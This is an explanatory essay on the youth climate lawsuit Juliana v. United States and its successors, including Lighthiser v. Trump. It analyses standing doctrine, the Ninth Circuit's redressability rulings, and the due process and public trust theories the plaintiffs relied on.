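# Juliana v. United States and the limits of suing for future generations over catastrophic risk

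## The lawsuit from filing to final dismissal, 2015 to 2025

*Juliana v. United States* was a climate change lawsuit that 21 young Americans brought against the federal government in August 2015. They argued that the government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting coal, oil and gas for half a century while knowing the danger. The case ended without a trial on 24 March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

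The plaintiffs in Juliana included "future generations", meaning people not yet born, and they sued over catastrophic harm from climate change. The outcome therefore matters to anyone who hopes to use American courts against a different catastrophe, such as one that advanced AI might cause.

Three levels of federal court handled the case. A federal suit begins in a district court, where a single judge hears the evidence. This one began in the district court in Oregon, before Judge Ann Aiken. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, which usually sits in panels of three judges. The Ninth Circuit is the court of appeals for Oregon and other western states. Above it is the Supreme Court, which chooses most of the cases it hears.

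### Who sued, whom, and for what

The 21 plaintiffs were between 8 and 19 years old when their lawyers filed the suit on 12 August 2015. Julia Olson, who led the legal team, had founded Our Children's Trust, an Oregon nonprofit that brings climate suits for young people. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Olson, Cotchett and colleagues, 2015) described each plaintiff's life. Kelsey Juliana, who was 19 and gave the case its name, had abandoned camping trips in Oregon because of wildfires. Alexander Loznak, 18, lived on a 570-acre farm his family had founded in 1868, and said heat and drought were harming its hazelnut orchard. Levi D., the youngest, lived on a barrier island of loose sand in Florida.

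The other two plaintiffs were Earth Guardians, a youth environmental organization, and Future Generations, for whom the climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian. A guardian is an adult who sues for someone who cannot sue alone, usually a child. Hansen, a former director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was also guardian for his granddaughter Sophie. The Justice Department questioned his role for future generations in a later petition, *In re United States* (2018), which referred to a guardian "purporting to represent" them.

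The defendants were the United States, President Obama, several White House offices or their heads, and eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. Because the plaintiffs sued officials in their official capacities, each new administration inherited the case.

Olson and colleagues attacked one project by name, a planned terminal for exporting natural gas at Coos Bay, Oregon. But their main target was the sum of federal policy: the leases, permits and subsidies that kept fossil fuels flowing. They made four legal claims:

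- The government had deprived the plaintiffs of life, liberty and property, against the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- It had denied children and future generations the equal protection of the law by favoring the adults of today.
- It had infringed a right to a stable climate, which the plaintiffs located in the Ninth Amendment, the clause that preserves rights the Constitution does not list.
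- It had breached the public trust doctrine, the principle that government holds certain natural resources in trust for the public, including people not yet born.

The plaintiffs sought a declaratory judgment and an injunction rather than money. A declaratory judgment states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to act, while an injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The injunction, their main request, would have required the government to prepare and carry out a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess carbon dioxide in the air. Olson and colleagues set the target at no more than 350 parts per million by 2100. By the time the Ninth Circuit first ended the case in *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the level had passed 410 and was still rising. The plaintiffs also asked for an inventory of national emissions and for the court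 to keep the case open to monitor and enforce the plan. This was a great deal to ask of one trial judge, and the size of the request shaped the rest of the case.

### Standing, and why a case can end before trial

A federal court will not hear a suit unless the plaintiff has standing. This requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real cases and controversies. It has three parts: injury in fact, causation and redressability.

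If a neighbor's washing machine leaks through the floor and brings down your kitchen ceiling, you have suffered an injury in fact, which is harm that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. A stranger who merely disapproves of the leak has not. Causation is the link between the defendant's conduct and your injury. It exists if the water came from the neighbor's machine, but not if it came through a hole in the roof.

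Redressability means that an order within the court's power would be likely to remedy the injury, at least in part. An order that the neighbor pay for a new ceiling would meet this test. But if the only remedy you want is for the judge to rewrite the city's plumbing code, you may lose on standing even though your ceiling is still damaged. A better code might well keep your next ceiling dry, but writing it is the city council's job.

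Standing concerns whether the court has power to hear the case, so judges take it up early. What the plaintiff must show depends on the stage. On a motion to dismiss, which is the defendant's request to throw the case out at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough. On a motion for summary judgment, which comes after the two sides have gathered evidence, the plaintiff needs enough evidence to show a genuine dispute. The plaintiff has to prove the facts only at trial. Some questions about standing, such as what a judge has power to order, are questions of law, and a court can decide them against the plaintiff while assuming that every allegation in the complaint is true. A dismissal for lack of standing therefore does not decide whether the defendant did wrong.

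### To the eve of trial, 2015 to 2018

The government moved to dismiss, and so did three industry groups that had joined the case on its side. On 10 November 2016, Aiken (2016) denied both motions in *Juliana, et al v United States of America, et al*. She held that the plaintiffs had standing and that the Constitution protects a right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. No federal judge had recognized such a right before.

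A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must ordinarily go through the trial before appealing. Over the next two years, the government tried to avoid this in three ways. It asked for a stay, an order that pauses proceedings. It sought an interlocutory appeal, which takes place in the middle of a case and normally needs the trial judge's agreement. It also petitioned for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order from a higher court telling a lower court what it must do.

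The government's early attempts to stop the case failed. The Ninth Circuit refused mandamus in March 2018. In July the Supreme Court refused a stay as premature, though it called the breadth of the claims "striking". On 15 October, in response to another round of government motions, Aiken removed the president as a defendant, dismissed the Ninth Amendment claim and narrowed the equal protection claim. The rest of the case was set for trial on 29 October.

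Three days after that ruling, the Justice Department petitioned the Supreme Court again. On 19 October, ten days before the trial was due to start, Chief Justice John Roberts issued an administrative stay, which paused the case while the justices considered the request and implied no view of its merits. On 2 November the Court lifted the stay and denied the request, noting that the government might still get relief from the Ninth Circuit.

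The plaintiffs' win helped them little, because the Ninth Circuit paused the trial on 8 November and invited Aiken to reconsider allowing an interlocutory appeal. On 21 November she relented and allowed one, adding that the case "would be better served by further factual development at trial." The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal on 26 December.

### Two orders to dismiss, 2020 to 2024

On 17 January 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, joined by Judge Mary Murguia, accepted that at least some plaintiffs had shown injury in fact, and enough on causation for that stage of the case. But the majority "reluctantly" concluded that the plaintiffs failed on redressability, because a court had no power to order the plan they wanted. It sent the case back to Aiken with instructions to dismiss it. Judge Josephine Staton dissented and would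 have let the case go to trial. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, which the court refused in February 2021.

The plaintiffs returned to Aiken in March 2021 and asked to amend their complaint. According to *Juliana v US*, University College Cork's summary of the litigation, they dropped their request for a remedial plan and argued that a declaration would itself relieve part of their injury. They also asked for a narrower injunction than before, but only if the judge thought it necessary. Aiken allowed the amendment on 1 June 2023, and the government again moved to dismiss.

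On 29 December 2023, Aiken granted the government's motion in part and denied it in part. That is how she put it in the conclusion of *Juliana v. The United States of America* (Aiken, 2023), though on an early page she wrote simply that she denied the motion. Our Children's Trust's own history of the case, *Juliana v. United States*, presents the ruling as a plain victory. Aiken dismissed the Ninth Amendment claim and the argument that children and future generations form a class with special constitutional protection, but she let the due process and public trust claims proceed. She also refused to certify another interlocutory appeal and told the parties to arrange a conference about next steps.

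On 2 February 2024 the government petitioned the Ninth Circuit for mandamus against Judge Aiken, its seventh such petition in the case by Our Children's Trust's count. In 2017 it had argued that Aiken was wrong about the law, but now it argued that she had disobeyed the appeals court's mandate. A mandate is the set of instructions an appeals court gives when it sends a case back, and the district judge must carry them out. Mandamus is an accepted remedy when a judge fails to do so.

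A new Ninth Circuit panel of Judges Bennett, Nelson and Miller granted the petition on 1 May 2024. Its ruling, *In re United States* (2024), rejected both of Aiken's reasons for allowing the amendment. One was that a Supreme Court decision after 2020 had changed the law. The panel answered that the decision concerned damages for a past injury, whereas the Juliana plaintiffs sought no damages.

Aiken's other reason was that the 2020 mandate had not forbidden an amendment, and this was a respectable argument. She relied on a 2019 decision about San Francisco herring fishermen. In that case too, the Ninth Circuit had told a district court to dismiss, and the district court had let the plaintiff amend anyway. The Ninth Circuit approved because its instruction had not addressed amendment. The 2024 panel did not discuss the herring case. It reasoned that the 2020 judges had already considered a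 declaration and found it inadequate, so neither the letter nor the spirit of their mandate allowed a second try. That is a fair reading of the 2020 opinion, but five pages that leave out the best precedent on the other side are a thin justification for ending a case that had lasted nearly nine years.

The panel told Aiken to dismiss the case immediately and without leave to amend, and she did so the same day. In her one-page order, *Juliana v. United States of America* (Aiken, 2024), she gave no reason except that the Ninth Circuit had instructed her to dismiss.

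### The Supreme Court's refusal, and what each side made of it

The Supreme Court was the only domestic court left to the plaintiffs. They filed a petition for certiorari, asking it to take the case, on 9 December 2024, and the Court denied the petition on 24 March 2025. The denial left the lower court's ruling in place but did not decide which side was right.

No court ever tried the facts, though the record was extensive. Aiken wrote in 2023 that she had held evidentiary hearings and reviewed thousands of pages of declarations and exhibits. The Ninth Circuit observed in 2020 that the government had largely not disputed the factual basis of the claims, and Hurwitz wrote in strong terms about how long federal officials had known of the danger. But at that stage the judges had to read the record in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, and Aiken herself acknowledged that facts "remain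 to be proved". Citing those passages as findings after a trial would therefore be a mistake.

On the day the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, the Justice Department (2025) issued a statement quoting Adam Gustafson, the acting head of its environment division. He said the plaintiffs' lawyers had "tied up the United States in litigation" for nearly a decade, persisting even after the Ninth Circuit had twice ordered a dismissal. He added that cases like this one distract the department from enforcing environmental law. Our Children's Trust, by contrast, said the government had "abused its power and misused the law" to silence the plaintiffs, above all through its repeated petitions for mandamus.

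Neither account is quite fair. Gustafson was right about the two orders, but his department had fought for years to prevent a trial that might have settled the matter sooner. Losing parties also have every right to ask a higher court for review. The charge of misuse fits the early petitions, which the courts refused, much better than the last one, which the Ninth Circuit granted. Some of the delay was neither side's fault, since Aiken took more than two years to decide whether the plaintiffs could amend their complaint.

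Fifteen of the 21 plaintiffs have since taken their complaint to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears petitions against governments in the Americas.

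## Why the courts said they could not help

The Juliana plaintiffs lost in 2020 on redressability alone. The Ninth Circuit majority decided several other points in their favor, including one that matters for later cases. The government had argued that anyone challenging federal agencies' conduct must sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs challenges to agency decisions. Judge Hurwitz answered that the Act only allows challenges to discrete decisions, while these plaintiffs objected to the combined effect of many. They could therefore bring their constitutional claims outside the Act if they had standing.

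### Injury in fact and causation

At least one plaintiff had to have suffered an injury in fact, and the majority named two who had. Jaime B. said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home and separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Levi D. had evacuated his house on the Florida coast several times because of flooding.

The government objected that climate change affects everyone, so no one's injury from it is personal. Hurwitz replied that the number of people hurt makes no difference if each has a concrete injury of their own. If a flood ruins a thousand kitchens, each owner has such an injury. A grievance that someone holds only as a member of the public, such as a wish to see the government obey the law, does not count.

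Judge Staton's dissent described the plaintiffs' interest as the survival of the country itself. Hurwitz replied that any injury from "the dissolution of the Republic" would fall on all citizens equally and so would not be particular enough for standing. This is awkward for anyone who wants to sue over a catastrophe. Levi D. met the injury requirement because water had already reached his house, and the prospect of losing the whole coast added nothing to his claim. The reasoning is also weaker than it looks, because people who lost their homes or lives as the country collapsed would suffer injuries as personal as Levi's, even though the end of the United States as a political body would affect everyone at once. Their main difficulty would be showing that the harm was imminent.

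To show causation, the plaintiffs had to connect federal policy to emissions and emissions to their injuries. The majority noted that the United States had produced over 25 percent of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and was still producing about 15 percent. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about exhaust from American vehicles, the Supreme Court had accepted about 6 percent as enough.

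About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the United States come from federal land and waters, where companies need federal permission to drill or mine. The plaintiffs' evidence of the government's part in emissions included leases for 107 coal tracts and 95,000 oil and gas wells, and $14.8 billion that the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, had provided for petroleum projects overseas.

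The government relied on *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), in which the Ninth Circuit had held that five oil refineries in Washington State contributed too little to global warming for anyone to trace an injury to them. Hurwitz distinguished the case because the Juliana plaintiffs blamed 50 years of national policy, not "a few isolated agency decisions". At that stage they needed only a genuine dispute about whether those policies were a substantial factor in their injuries, and they had one. The breadth of the suit helped them on causation but not afterwards.

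### Would an order reduce the harm?

To establish redressability, the plaintiffs had to show that the order they wanted was substantially likely to reduce their injuries and that a court had the power to issue it.

The majority doubted that the requested relief would remedy the plaintiffs' injuries, mainly because of what the plaintiffs' own experts had said. None had said that ending the federal leases and subsidies would by itself prevent further injury, or even stop carbon dioxide from rising. Many of the emissions responsible came from other countries or private sources, or had entered the air decades ago. One expert called for "nearly complete decarbonization", and another wanted changes in everything from light bulbs to aircraft. The plaintiffs conceded that no order could solve climate change, but said their injuries would be "to some extent ameliorated". The majority was skeptical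 that this was enough, but left the point undecided.

Staton, a trial judge from California sitting on the panel as a visitor, thought that slowing the harm was itself a remedy. The injury that mattered to her was climate change beyond a point of no return, most of which still lay ahead, so a court order that merely postponed that point would be worth having. The majority had treated any relief as a drop in the bucket, but she wrote that the bucket was close to overflowing: "These final drops matter. A lot." In her view, each cut in emissions became more valuable as the point of no return came closer.

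She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defenses while an asteroid approached. In a footnote she added that the comparison would be more accurate if the government had first sped the asteroid up. Legal Planet's *Deciding a Climate Case in the Shadow of the Supreme Court* (2020), a post on an environmental law blog, quoted the comparison and found it ironic that the judges had recognized an existential threat and then declined to do anything about it.

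The sharpest legal dispute at this step was over *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Massachusetts and others sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) after it refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Supreme Court held that Massachusetts had standing. Cleaner American cars would not reverse global warming, and emissions from China and India were about to grow, but the Court reasoned that regulation would still "slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere." On its face, the *Juliana* plaintiffs' argument was the same.

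Hurwitz gave two reasons why Massachusetts v. EPA did not help the plaintiffs. In that case, Congress had granted a right to challenge the agency's refusal to regulate, and someone exercising such a procedural right does not have to fully meet the usual test of redressability. Massachusetts was also a sovereign state, which the Supreme Court had said deserved special consideration. The Juliana plaintiffs were private individuals relying on a substantive constitutional right.

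Staton's reply focused on what the relaxed test excused Massachusetts from proving. The state did not have to prove that the agency would change its mind if forced to reconsider. But the Supreme Court still had to decide whether lower emissions would help Massachusetts if the agency did change its mind, and it decided that they would. That part of the reasoning has nothing to do with procedure or with who is suing. Lifson, Bustos and colleagues (2020), also writing on Legal Planet, agreed with Staton and found the majority's argument hard to reconcile with the earlier case.

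Staton's argument is stronger than the majority's on this point. The majority had just used the 6 percent figure from *Massachusetts v. EPA* to support causation, and it is odd to accept that a share of emissions is large enough to cause an injury but doubt that cutting it would help. However, the plaintiffs would have lost even if the majority had agreed with her about this.

### Does a court have the power to make the order?

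The majority rejected the second step. Hurwitz wrote that any effective plan would require many policy decisions that belong to Congress and the president, such as how much to invest in public transit and how fast to move to renewable energy. The plaintiffs answered that the judge could order the government to produce a plan and leave those choices to officials. Hurwitz thought this only delayed the problem, because the judge would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades.

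The majority relied on *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) for the idea that judges need a workable standard before they take on such a job. That case was about partisan gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. The Supreme Court accepted that extreme gerrymandering might violate the Constitution but held that federal courts could not hear claims about it, because it found no "limited and precise" standard for deciding how much partisanship was too much. The Court thought even a proposed mathematical comparison between the disputed map and a baseline map was too hard for judges to manage. Hurwitz reasoned that, if so, judging a national climate plan must be harder still.

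Staton called *Rucho* "inapposite" because the Constitution gives state legislatures the job of drawing districts but does not assign climate change to any branch. She also argued that no one in *Rucho* could tell when a violation had occurred, whereas scientists might be able to identify the emissions level that leads to irreversible disaster. The plaintiffs' experts had offered 350 parts per million as the level needed for a stable climate, and a trial could test that figure.

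She pointed out that federal courts had taken on large jobs before, ordering the overhaul of California's prisons and the desegregation of public schools, which meant reviewing thousands of local policies over decades. Courts also routinely grant less than a plaintiff asks for. At this stage, she argued, the panel only had to decide whether the trial judge could fashion some meaningful relief if the plaintiffs won.

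The school cases are a good answer to the objection about scale but a weaker one to the objection about standards. A judge could visit a school district and see whether it had stopped assigning children by race. But a judge cannot tell from a target of 350 parts per million whether this year's transit budget complies with the Constitution, and the United States could not reach that target alone whatever its courts ordered. The asteroid comparison has the same defect, because switching the defenses back on takes one order and anyone can check whether the government has obeyed it.

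Staton's point about partial relief is harder to dismiss. The majority declared only the remedial plan beyond its power. Hurwitz observed that an order to stop the leasing and subsidies would interfere with authority that Congress had given the executive, but his main objection was that it would not do enough, and he had left open whether partial relief would suffice.

Jonathan Adler, a law professor, defended the result on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy on the day of the ruling. He argued that the majority had reached "the result compelled by a proper understanding of existing precedent", and that the outcome was almost certainly inevitable because the Supreme Court had shown so little sympathy for the suit. He was probably right about where the case was heading, but "compelled" is too strong, because the Supreme Court said of the suit in 2018 that whether courts could hear these claims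 "presents substantial grounds for difference of opinion".

Some critics found consolation in the majority's decision to rule on standing rather than the political question doctrine, which puts certain subjects entirely beyond the courts. *Rucho* was a political question case, and Staton complained that by relying on it the majority had blurred that doctrine into standing. But Hurwitz said expressly that he was not finding a political question. Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit’s Juliana Decision*, argued that this left room for a better-designed suit, since a political question ruling would have barred all constitutional climate claims in the Ninth Circuit. Young plaintiffs have been trying to design such a suit since then.

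### Asking only for a declaratory judgment

The Juliana plaintiffs were the first to redesign their case. They dropped their request for a court-ordered plan and relied on a declaratory judgment, hoping to avoid the question of whether a court had the power to grant the remedy, since judges routinely declare what the law is. But their case then depended entirely on the other requirement, that the ruling would reduce the harm.

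The 2020 majority thought a declaration "unlikely by itself to remediate their alleged injuries absent further court action." It might comfort the plaintiffs, but under Supreme Court precedent that does not count as a remedy. The ruling would not make Levi D.'s house any safer unless officials chose to change energy policy or the court issued further orders, which it had no power to do. The panel that ended the case in May 2024 treated the point as settled.

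This is somewhat unfair to declaratory judgments, since officials often comply with them without being forced to, which is much of the reason for having them. But it is hard to say what complying with this one would have involved. The Interior Department could not have worked out which lease to refuse from a ruling that national energy policy as a whole violates the Constitution.

The plaintiffs' last petition to the Supreme Court, in December 2024, argued that other appeals courts were more willing to hear suits seeking declarations. It also cited *Gutierrez v. Saenz*, a Texas death penalty case that the justices had recently agreed to hear. Ruben Gutierrez, a death row prisoner, wanted DNA testing of evidence from his case and sought a declaration that the Texas rules preventing it were unconstitutional. As in *Juliana*, a federal appeals court had found that he lacked standing because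 a declaration would probably not change what an official did, in this case the prosecutor's refusal to allow the testing.

The justices refused to hear Juliana in March 2025, while Gutierrez's case was still pending. In June they ruled that he had standing, because it was enough that a declaration would remove one legal barrier to the testing. The ruling came too late for the Juliana plaintiffs, but it might not have helped them anyway. Gutierrez needed one prosecutor to hand over some evidence, and a declaration would remove a specific reason for refusing. Levi D. needed his house protected from flooding, and no single barrier of that kind was preventing it.

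The Ninth Circuit has since applied its view of declarations to another youth climate suit. In *G.B. v. USEPA* (Smith, 2026), it rejected a challenge by 18 young Californians to the way the EPA weighs costs and benefits. The agency sometimes discounts future effects, giving them less weight than present ones, and the plaintiffs said this led to weaker climate rules. Their original complaint sought only a declaration. According to the summary in the litigation database Climate Case Chart (*Genesis B. v. EPA*), the court held that Juliana foreclosed that remedy and that any benefit from it was speculative.

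### Lighthiser v. Trump

*Lighthiser v. Trump* was a more thorough redesign of the *Juliana* suit. Our Children's Trust brought it in 2025 for 22 young people, including several of the earlier plaintiffs. They challenged three executive orders that President Trump had signed that year to promote fossil fuels, rather than half a century of policy. They asked for a declaration that the orders were unlawful and an injunction against carrying them out, which is a more familiar kind of request than a remedial plan.

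Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana held a two-day hearing in *Lighthiser v. Trump* in September 2025. Five of the plaintiffs and five experts testified about climate change, energy and health, and the government called no witnesses. Christensen ruled on 15 October that the plaintiffs had met the injury and causation requirements. One of their experts estimated that the executive orders they were challenging would add 205 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. The government said the first figure was less than 1 percent of the world total, but Christensen still considered it a meaningful contribution.

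Christensen was also more receptive than the Juliana majority to the argument that an order would reduce the harm. In June 2025, the Supreme Court had let fuel producers challenge California's clean car rules in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*, saying that even one dollar of extra revenue would count as redress. If one dollar is enough, Christensen wrote, then avoiding 205 million tons of pollution a year should be too. This is a strong argument, and it fits well with Staton's view of partial remedies.

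Christensen dismissed the case anyway, because of the limits on judicial power. The plaintiffs wanted to stop 12 agencies from "implementing" the orders, and he could not see how to enforce such a ban. Some of the agency actions they complained about did not mention the orders, while others cited them alongside separate legal authority. He would have had to examine every climate-related action since 20 January 2025 and decide why the agency had taken it. The Ninth Circuit had ruled out that kind of supervision in Juliana in 2020, and he read the decision "to mandate this outcome". He added that if the Ninth Circuit disagreed, he would welcome the case back and decide it on the merits.

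Christensen was less careful with the precedents on declarations. He set *Gutierrez* aside as a procedural due process case and said that *Juliana* had distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* in the same way, but the procedural right in *Massachusetts* came from a statute. The mistake probably made no difference, because he also reasoned that, in practice, a declaration would not by itself restore the country's energy policy from before Trump took office.

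Seth Jaffe, an environmental lawyer, grew doubtful about citizens' climate suits after the 2024 order in Juliana. A week after Christensen's ruling, he wrote in *The Prospects For Climate Change Litigation Against the United States Government* (2025) that the grounds for doubt were getting stronger. On 2 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit unanimously affirmed the dismissal in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). The judges did not decide whether the plaintiffs had been injured, but they went further than Christensen by holding that causation failed as well. Agencies have many reasons for what they do, so the plaintiffs could only guess that the executive orders had caused any given decision. Blocking the orders might also change little, because agencies could take similar steps under other laws.

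On the question of power, the judges said the injunction would put one trial court in charge of the executive branch's energy policy. They also objected that the plaintiffs were challenging hundreds of agency actions together, which bypassed the procedures Congress had set up for such challenges. This objection is hard to reconcile with Juliana, which had let constitutional claims proceed outside the Administrative Procedure Act. The 2026 panel also cited *Seminole Tribe v. Florida*, a precedent that the 2020 panel had set aside because it involved no claim that the federal government was violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. The precedent is a better fit for the Lighthiser claims that agencies had exceeded their statutory powers, but the panel did not distinguish those claims from the constitutional ones.

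Our Children's Trust objected in *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that courts routinely review executive orders without taking over the policy behind them, and that young people would now have to fight "agency action by agency action" as the harm grew. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels. On 10 August the court refused to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. No active judge had favored a rehearing, according to Clark's *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders* (2026).

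In the Ninth Circuit, a climate suit that challenges enough policy to account for a serious share of emissions is now likely to need more supervision than a court will provide. A suit over a single decision is easy to supervise but may fail on causation, as the suit over five refineries did in *Bellon*.

Our Children's Trust is now challenging a single decision in a different court. On 16 November 2026, 21 young people, 16 of them from *Lighthiser v. Trump*, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the narrow target is a deliberate response to the Ninth Circuit's objection to sweeping injunctions. To show causation, the lawyers say the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California emits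 from all its energy use.

The D.C. court does not have to follow Juliana, but it has a discouraging precedent of its own. In 2009 it denied standing to plaintiffs who could say only that serious climate effects "may" occur at some point. The new petitioners, however, can point to harm that has already happened. A win for them would restore the power plant rule and leave the rest of federal energy policy unchanged.

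## Whose rights were claimed, and on what legal basis

The courts that dismissed *Juliana* never decided whether the plaintiffs had the rights they claimed, or whether people not yet born could claim any. Standing rested entirely on the injuries of living children, though the case is easily remembered as a suit on behalf of future generations.

### Living children and people not yet born

Most of the plaintiffs were too young to vote, and Olson and colleagues expected many of them to be alive in 2100. The plaintiffs needed no special theory of standing, because courts assess a child's injury in the same way as an adult's. Jayden F.'s injury was the flooding of the family home in Rayne, Louisiana. One morning in August 2016, the 13-year-old stepped out of bed into ankle-deep water, and by the end of the day sewage was running through the house.

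In the complaint, Olson and colleagues wrote that Future Generations "retain no rights of suffrage, though they will be the majority of tomorrow." They claimed that these plaintiffs had a legal right to inherit well-managed natural resources, and that the government was threatening their lives, liberties and property with effects that might last for millennia. But they could not describe an injury to a particular person, as they could with the flooding of Jayden's bedroom, because no member of Future Generations existed yet.

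James Hansen was to speak for future generations in court as their guardian. This role has a precedent in property law, where courts sometimes appoint a guardian for unborn heirs when a family is fighting over a trust. Those heirs, however, have a possible share in a specific estate, while Hansen claimed to represent unborn people in general and their interest in the climate.

The government and the industry groups challenged the standing of Future Generations on several grounds. Aiken (2016) explained in a footnote to *Opinion and Order* that she had already found that the young plaintiffs had standing, so she did not need to decide whether anyone else did.

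If one plaintiff is entitled to sue, a court normally doesn't have to decide whether the others are. This makes sense when all the plaintiffs want the same thing. Suppose you sue over a leak that brought down your kitchen ceiling, and the tenant who will move in next year joins your suit to ask for the same repair. The judge can order the repair because of your damage, without deciding whether the tenant was entitled to sue. The Ninth Circuit followed this rule in 2020.

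In 2016, Aiken also left open whether young people or future generations were a "suspect" class, a group that courts specially protect against discrimination. She later ruled that they were not. In discussing the public trust doctrine, she said only that she was "mindful of the intergenerational dimensions" of it.

*Juliana* set no precedent on whether people not yet born can sue. Future Generations lost along with the other plaintiffs in 2020 because of redressability, not because they were unborn. Aiken's rulings on suspect classes do not bind other courts because she was a trial judge. By September 2024 the question had receded. Our Children's Trust's *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2024), a request for the Supreme Court to undo the final dismissal, listed only the 21 young people as petitioners.

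### A right to a climate that can sustain human life

The plaintiffs' main theory was substantive due process, the doctrine that the Constitution's due process guarantee protects some basic rights that the text does not list, such as the right to marry. If a right is "fundamental", the government can infringe it only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. Otherwise the government needs only a rational means to a legitimate end. Judge Aiken thought federal energy policy would easily pass the second test, so the claim depended on whether the right was fundamental.

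Aiken had "no doubt" that it was, and she defined it as a right to a climate in which people can survive. She relied mainly on *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognized a right to same-sex marriage. In that case, the Supreme Court said that history guides the search for fundamental rights but does not limit it, and described marriage as a foundation of society. Aiken reasoned that a stable climate is more literally a foundation, because without it no one can exercise a right to life, liberty or property.

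The government and the industry groups objected that courts had consistently refused to recognize a right to be free from pollution or climate change. Aiken responded by limiting the right to cases where the government's conduct was substantially damaging the climate in a way that would cause deaths, shorten lives, damage property widely, threaten food supplies and dramatically alter the planet's ecosystem. A minor or even moderate contribution to warming would not violate the Constitution, but a plaintiff would not have to show that humanity was heading for extinction.

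This limit is a sensible attempt to keep gas station permits out of constitutional law. It does not answer the objection that judges should not create such rights, and that objection has become stronger since 2016. Aiken also relied on *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion decision, as an example of how courts find rights that the Constitution does not list. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and required such rights to be deeply rooted in the nation's history. A right to a stable climate is hard to find in that history, since hardly anyone knew the climate could be destabilized. A federal court in Pennsylvania had already rejected the right in 2019.

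### State-created danger

The due process theory fits things the government does, such as leasing land to coal companies. The plaintiffs also complained of things it had failed to do, such as setting stricter limits on power plants and cars. The Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* was an obstacle to this second complaint.

Joshua DeShaney was a four-year-old in Wisconsin whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse but left him in the home. The Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's right to due process, because the Constitution restrains the government from harming people but usually gives it no duty to protect them from one another.

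Lower courts recognize two exceptions. The government must look after people it has taken into custody, such as prisoners. It can also be liable when its own acts put a person in danger, which courts call a state-created danger. In *Kennedy v. City of Ridgefield*, a Ninth Circuit case that Aiken cited, a woman had accused a teenage neighbor of molesting her daughter. A police officer promised to warn her before he told the boy's family about the accusation, but he told them first. The boy shot her and her husband that night.

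Under Aiken's test, the *Juliana* plaintiffs had to prove that the government's acts created the danger, that it knew this, and that it failed to prevent the harm out of deliberate indifference. They had good evidence that the government knew. At a hearing they supplied a timeline that began in 1955. The Ninth Circuit later pointed to a 1965 warning from the Johnson administration and a 1983 report in which the Environmental Protection Agency called a "wait and see" policy extremely risky.

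The government's main objection was that the theory would let people challenge almost any federal program. Someone could sue over a foreign policy that raised the risk of war, or a safety rule that seemed too weak. Aiken replied that the demanding standard of proof would limit such suits, and admitted that it posed "a significant challenge" for the Juliana plaintiffs.

She may have understated the difficulty. Under Ninth Circuit law, the plaintiffs had to show that they were worse off than if the government had not acted at all. That comparison is easy in *Kennedy*, because the officer could have kept his promise. It is much harder to say how warm the planet would be if the federal government had never leased land or subsidized oil, because private landowners and other countries would still have sold a great deal of oil.

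### The public trust

The public trust doctrine was the most natural legal basis for future generations' claims in the case. It comes from Roman law, which treated the air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to everyone. The leading American case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). The Illinois legislature had given a railroad company the land under part of Chicago's harbor, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not give away property it held in trust for the people.

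Mary Wood, a law professor at the University of Oregon, extended this idea from harbors to the atmosphere. In her book *Nature's Trust* (2014), she argued that government is a trustee of essential natural resources, so it must protect them from damage as well as refrain from selling them. A trustee cannot let trust property decay, even if the current beneficiaries don't want to pay for repairs. Aiken relied on Wood's book for this duty to protect, and on general trust law for the principle that a trustee owes the duty equally to present and future beneficiaries.

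Wood's theory had done badly in court before *Juliana*. Advocates had filed atmospheric trust cases against the federal government and all 50 states, and Legal Planet's *And a Child Shall Sue Them* (2015) reported that courts almost everywhere had dismissed them on threshold grounds. In the federal case, *Alec L.*, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the public trust doctrine has no basis in the federal Constitution. The court relied on *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012), in which the Supreme Court said the doctrine "remains a matter of state law."

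That is the main objection to the theory in a federal suit. Aiken answered that *PPL Montana* concerned who owned certain riverbeds, so the justices had no reason to consider what trust duties the federal government might have over its own property. She also cited two trial court decisions from the 1980s holding that the federal government takes over a public trust when it acquires shoreline from a state. She did not decide whether the atmosphere is trust property, because the plaintiffs had also alleged harm to the sea, and the federal government holds the seabed between three and twelve miles from the coast.

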